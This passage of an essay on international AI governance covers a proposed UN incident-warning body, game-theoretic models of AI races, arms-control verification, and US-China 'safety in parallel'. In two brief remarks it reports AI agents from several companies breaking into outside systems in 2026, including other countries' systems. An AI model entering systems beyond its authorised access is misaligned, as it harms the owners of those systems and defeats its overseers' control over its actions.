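A communication line between Washington and Beijing does not help other countries whose systems an American or Chinese AI agent might enter, as Australia discovered in 2026. In September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Union issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which proposed a UN body.

Such a body would be most useful if it had powers the Panel lacks, such as a right to inspect models. It could then investigate the new model in State B instead of waiting for someone to publish a study. But nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so inspections would need the consent of both governments. Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control. Trump declared on the same trip that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes American consent to inspections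 unlikely for now.

A UN body could more easily begin by receiving incident warnings from any government or company and passing them to the affected countries. It would need a staffed office and a list of contacts, but no access to model weights. This service alone would help small states that have no direct channel to the US or Chinese government.

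## Whether better information would lead states to agree

Chip counts, technical proofs, audits and incident warnings would give states information they now lack, and supporters of these measures hope that better-informed states would agree to more. This hope is reasonable if ignorance is the main obstacle, but governments can also refuse a deal because they understand each other's aims well. Theorists who study races for dangerous technologies have found that some kinds of information can make a race worse.

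### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) contains the best-known model of such a race. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the higher score builds its AI first, and that AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if the rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

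Suppose µ is 2, e is 1, State A has a capability of 1.4, and State B has a capability of 1.2. If neither state knows anyone's capability, including its own, each expects an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by 0.1 would raise that chance by about 5 percentage points, but it would add a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases that the state would have won anyway. The added risk slightly outweighs the better chance of winning, so both states keep all their precautions.

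If each state knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that capability, because a weak state can win only by taking risks. State A, with a capability of 1.4, chooses 0.7, and State B, with a capability of 1.2, chooses 0.6. State A wins, with a 30% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, State B drops all its precautions, since it has nothing to lose, and scores 1.2. State A has to cut its safety level to 0.2 to avoid being overtaken, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%.

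| Capabilities of the two states | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.2 | 0% | 30% | 80% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Public information reduces the danger when one state is far ahead, because the leader can see that it has no need to hurry. When the states are close, it makes the situation more dangerous. With these numbers, public information increases the danger on average.

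The result can reverse when rivals are less hostile. If e is 0.5 and µ is 1, the average chance of disaster is 56% when each state knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public. More competitors generally raise the risk. With five teams instead of two in the original example, it is at least 60% whatever the teams know. This matters for AI because American companies are competing with one another as well as with China.

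### When a small lead may not win

In that model the higher score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If State A's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.2, State A wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20.

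Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In their main example, this happens when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6. Below that level, a state that sees a rival close behind gains little by cutting precautions, since luck may settle the race anyway, and a state that sees it is far behind still has good reason not to take desperate risks. As in the earlier model, states would be safest if they did not know even their own capabilities, but no government can choose such ignorance.

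They illustrate the model with four historical cases.

| | Rivals close in capability | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Progress secret | South Africa built nuclear weapons without setting off a race | The United States overestimated Soviet missile numbers and built rapidly |
| Progress public | The Soviet satellite Sputnik started the space race | Most states without nuclear weapons stay out of a race they would lose |

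In the missile case, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped to discourage the Americans, who instead hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented part of that build-up. But the four cases illustrate the model rather than test it, and each has other possible explanations.

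Nobody has measured how decisive a lead in AI would be. Chinese models trail American ones by only six or seven months despite a large gap in chips, which suggests a small lead is hard to turn into a lasting victory. If so, openness about capabilities is fairly safe, but it would become riskier if AI systems began to automate AI research, because a small lead could then grow quickly. A state that believes a small lead will be decisive has a reason to cut corners even if it is wrong.

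Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which even the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Both sides then invest less in safety, because each side's precautions remove less of the total danger. This version seems to fit AI better, since agents from several companies broke into outside systems in 2026 although no company had won the race.

### Knowing the danger and trusting the rival

In both models, states know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, which real governments do not. The modeled states also choose their precautions alone and cannot make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information can play a different role when agreements are possible, because each state can then make its restraint depend on the other's. The models are therefore evidence about the effects of knowing a rival's capability, but not of knowing the danger or checking whether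 a rival keeps its promises.

Suppose State A would gain 10 from a lead in AI and lose 100 in a disaster, and State B has promised to hold back. If racing ahead adds 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster, State A expects to gain 10 and lose 5, so it races. If racing adds 20 points, it expects to gain 10 and lose 20, so it holds back. If officials disagree about whether the figure is 5 or 20, ignorance is an obstacle to agreement, and better science could remove it.

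But knowing about the danger may not be enough to make states agree. If State A expects State B to race anyway and take much the same risk, holding back would give up the lead without protecting State A from the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when the winner gains a large advantage, rivals can race no matter how severe the shared catastrophe would be.

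*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the case for racing, which it describes as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing raises the risks, brings smaller rewards than its supporters expect, and makes rivals more likely to race too. That argument is persuasive if State B's choice depends on State A's, but State A would still want to verify for itself that State B was holding back.

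### Inspections that reveal too much

A state could prove that it was keeping a promise by letting its rival look anywhere, but states seldom do this, even though arms races are expensive for both sides. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain this by arguing that any deal has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, and it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

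As an example with invented numbers, suppose State B would gain 30 by cheating successfully and lose 20 if State A caught it. State B would no longer gain on average from cheating once the chance of detection reached 60%. Suppose also that State A gains 15 from the deal. It would break the deal if it could gain more than 15 by exploiting an inspection.

| Monitoring | Chance of catching State B | State A's gain from exploiting what it learns | Would a deal hold? |
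|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 0 | No, State B would cheat |
| Chip counts and sealed devices | 65% | 5 | Yes |
| Full access to sites, weights and staff | 95% | 40 | No, State A would exploit it |

If only the first and last options existed, the two states would reach no deal, even though both wanted one. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing except cheating, no matter how tempting cheating is. This result is the strongest theoretical support for the technical proofs that limit disclosure.

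Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A state that refuses access to its AI models may likewise be trying only to keep the models themselves secret.

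Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in places where spies could see them. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because Britain feared that inspections would expose how small its military stocks were, and partly because a civilian factory could quickly switch to making bombers. AI is more like aircraft than warships, because the same chips can run medical research and cyberattacks.

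Coe and Vaynman point out that those powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Such a ban would have been easier to check but would have greatly harmed their economies. A limit on all large training runs has a similar drawback. Their model treats arming as only an expense that both sides would like to avoid, whereas a company that trains a frontier model also expects to sell it. States may therefore gain less from an AI deal than from an arms deal, so the theory's optimistic result is less certain to apply.

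### Weights, test results and locations

The trade-off is worst for a model's weights, because an inspector who copied them would have the whole model. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) finds that attacks succeed more often when attackers have a model's weights, and that knowing its training data and methods also helps them. It adds that even full openness still requires trust in the developer. Training is hard to reproduce exactly, so an inspector may be unable to show that the disclosed data produced the weights.

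Protected reruns could help with this as well as with checking a model's answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning a small part of the recorded training in a data centre that both states trust and reporting only whether the results match. They estimate the method would take one to six years to develop, and note that different training records might lead to the same weights.

Test results are easier to share, but the risk depends on how detailed they are. State A could learn from a full set of scores how far State B had progressed, and that knowledge can speed up a close race. Details of the answers could also help people who want to misuse the model. A statement that a model passed or failed an agreed test reveals less. The method behind the test is safer still to share, unless it explains how to build the ability being tested.

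Revealing a data centre's location could help a rival bomb or sabotage it. This risk is fairly small for big commercial sites, since satellites can already find most of them, but much greater for military or secret ones. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had the same pattern, according to Coe and Vaynman. Inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, because access to those bases would have helped an enemy choose targets.

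*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes fitting AI hardware with devices that check compliance. A military data centre could stay cut off from outside networks and release only minimal statements that it had followed the rules. But those statements would cover only sites with the devices. A state would find it hard to let others search for secret sites without revealing where its other sensitive facilities are.

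### Rivalry without ignorance

Better monitoring is useful only to states that might want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to an agreement in principle before anyone can seriously consider enforcing one. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that meaningful arms control with China and Russia is impossible because they want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve.

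Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears willing to accept strict limits on AI. After the September summit, Trump said the United States would not slow down, adding, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Even while calling for AI development to be paced, Dario Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger and asked for continued restrictions on chip sales to China, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

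China's foreign ministry dismissed the Anthropic CEO's call for an AI slowdown as fearmongering. The state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. In December Gao Wen, who sits on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which takes the quotation from the *South China Morning Post*, adds that Gao favours rules to make AI systems trustworthy. China therefore objects more to limits on progress than to safety rules.

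Perfect information would not remove this conflict. If the United States and China could each see every chip in the other's country, the United States could check that China was obeying a freeze. But a freeze would keep China in second place, and a limit that let China catch up would end the United States' lead.

Accurate information could even weaken support for talks. Trump has claimed that the US leads China in AI by at least a year, about twice the usual outside estimates. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that this confidence gives Trump more room to approve discussions with China. A joint test showing that the two countries have similar capabilities might leave him less room. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

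The opposite view is that verification changes what politicians can accept. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opponents can block arms deals largely because no acceptable inspection would convince them that the other side was complying. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to freeze their missile forces in 1964. Though still bitter rivals, they succeeded in similar talks a few years later, after spy satellites had made missiles easier to count.

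The talks on intermediate-range missiles are more ambiguous. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. A narrower scheme revealed fewer secrets and made a treaty possible. But Soviet leaders also had to decide that their own military was exaggerating the danger of inspections, and that decision was partly political.

*The IAEA Solution* describes another kind of agreement between rivals, in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between the two states falls within a certain range.

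Verification seems unlikely to make states want limits if they do not already. But it can make a deal safer for leaders who want one, and it can deprive opponents of a strong argument.

### Improving safety in parallel

States can also improve safety without promising each other anything. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expects each government to reduce risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The two would warn each other about new threats, share methods for finding and limiting dangerous abilities, and treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

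Some safety methods also make models more capable, so governments would have to choose what to share. As a rule of thumb, Sheehan suggests that a technique making a model 25% safer and 2% more capable is worth giving even to an adversary. He argues that the United States and China can learn from each other, since the United States has a longer record of technical research on frontier safety and China has more practice in registering and testing models under national rules.

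Each government would also learn something about the other from these exchanges. Without information, leaders are likely to assume that the rival has abandoned safety to go faster. Sheehan accepts that American officials could not simply believe a Chinese statement that Beijing takes a risk seriously. But a detailed conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards. Such evidence is weaker than verification, but it could still correct a dangerous misunderstanding.

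Sheehan opposes offering China more chips in return for more safety work, arguing that a government that makes a half-hearted concession won't do the work well. This seems right for research and testing, which depend on real effort. The argument is less convincing for a limit on training, because inspectors can count chips whatever the state's motives.

The approach also has a risk, because governments may deploy AI sooner if shared methods make it safer. Neither state would have promised to stop if its safeguards failed. Sheehan acknowledges that the approach might not be enough, but it requires little that either government has refused.

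### Which information helps

| What a state learns about its rival | Likely effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is keeping a specific promise | Helps, if the inspection reveals little else | Fairly strong, from theory and several arms control cases |
| How it tests models and limits dangers | Probably helps | Weak, mainly the judgement of specialists |
| That it is far ahead or far behind | Often reduces the pressure to cut corners | Moderate, from models and disputed cases |
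| That it is close | May speed up the race if a small lead is decisive | Moderate in theory, untested for AI |
| Its weights, weak safeguards or secret sites | Harms, because the other state can exploit them | Strong in principle, with close parallels in arms control |

Knowledge about the technology itself, such as a reliable estimate of its dangers, would probably help too, if each state also expected the other to act on it.

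States have not made an agreement to limit AI, so none of these judgements is based on one. The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker, although private companies build most frontier AI. Even so, the case for sharing safety methods and proof of compliance is stronger than the case for sharing everything. Governments should be most careful with precise comparisons of whose AI systems are ahead, although companies and newspapers already publish such comparisons every week.
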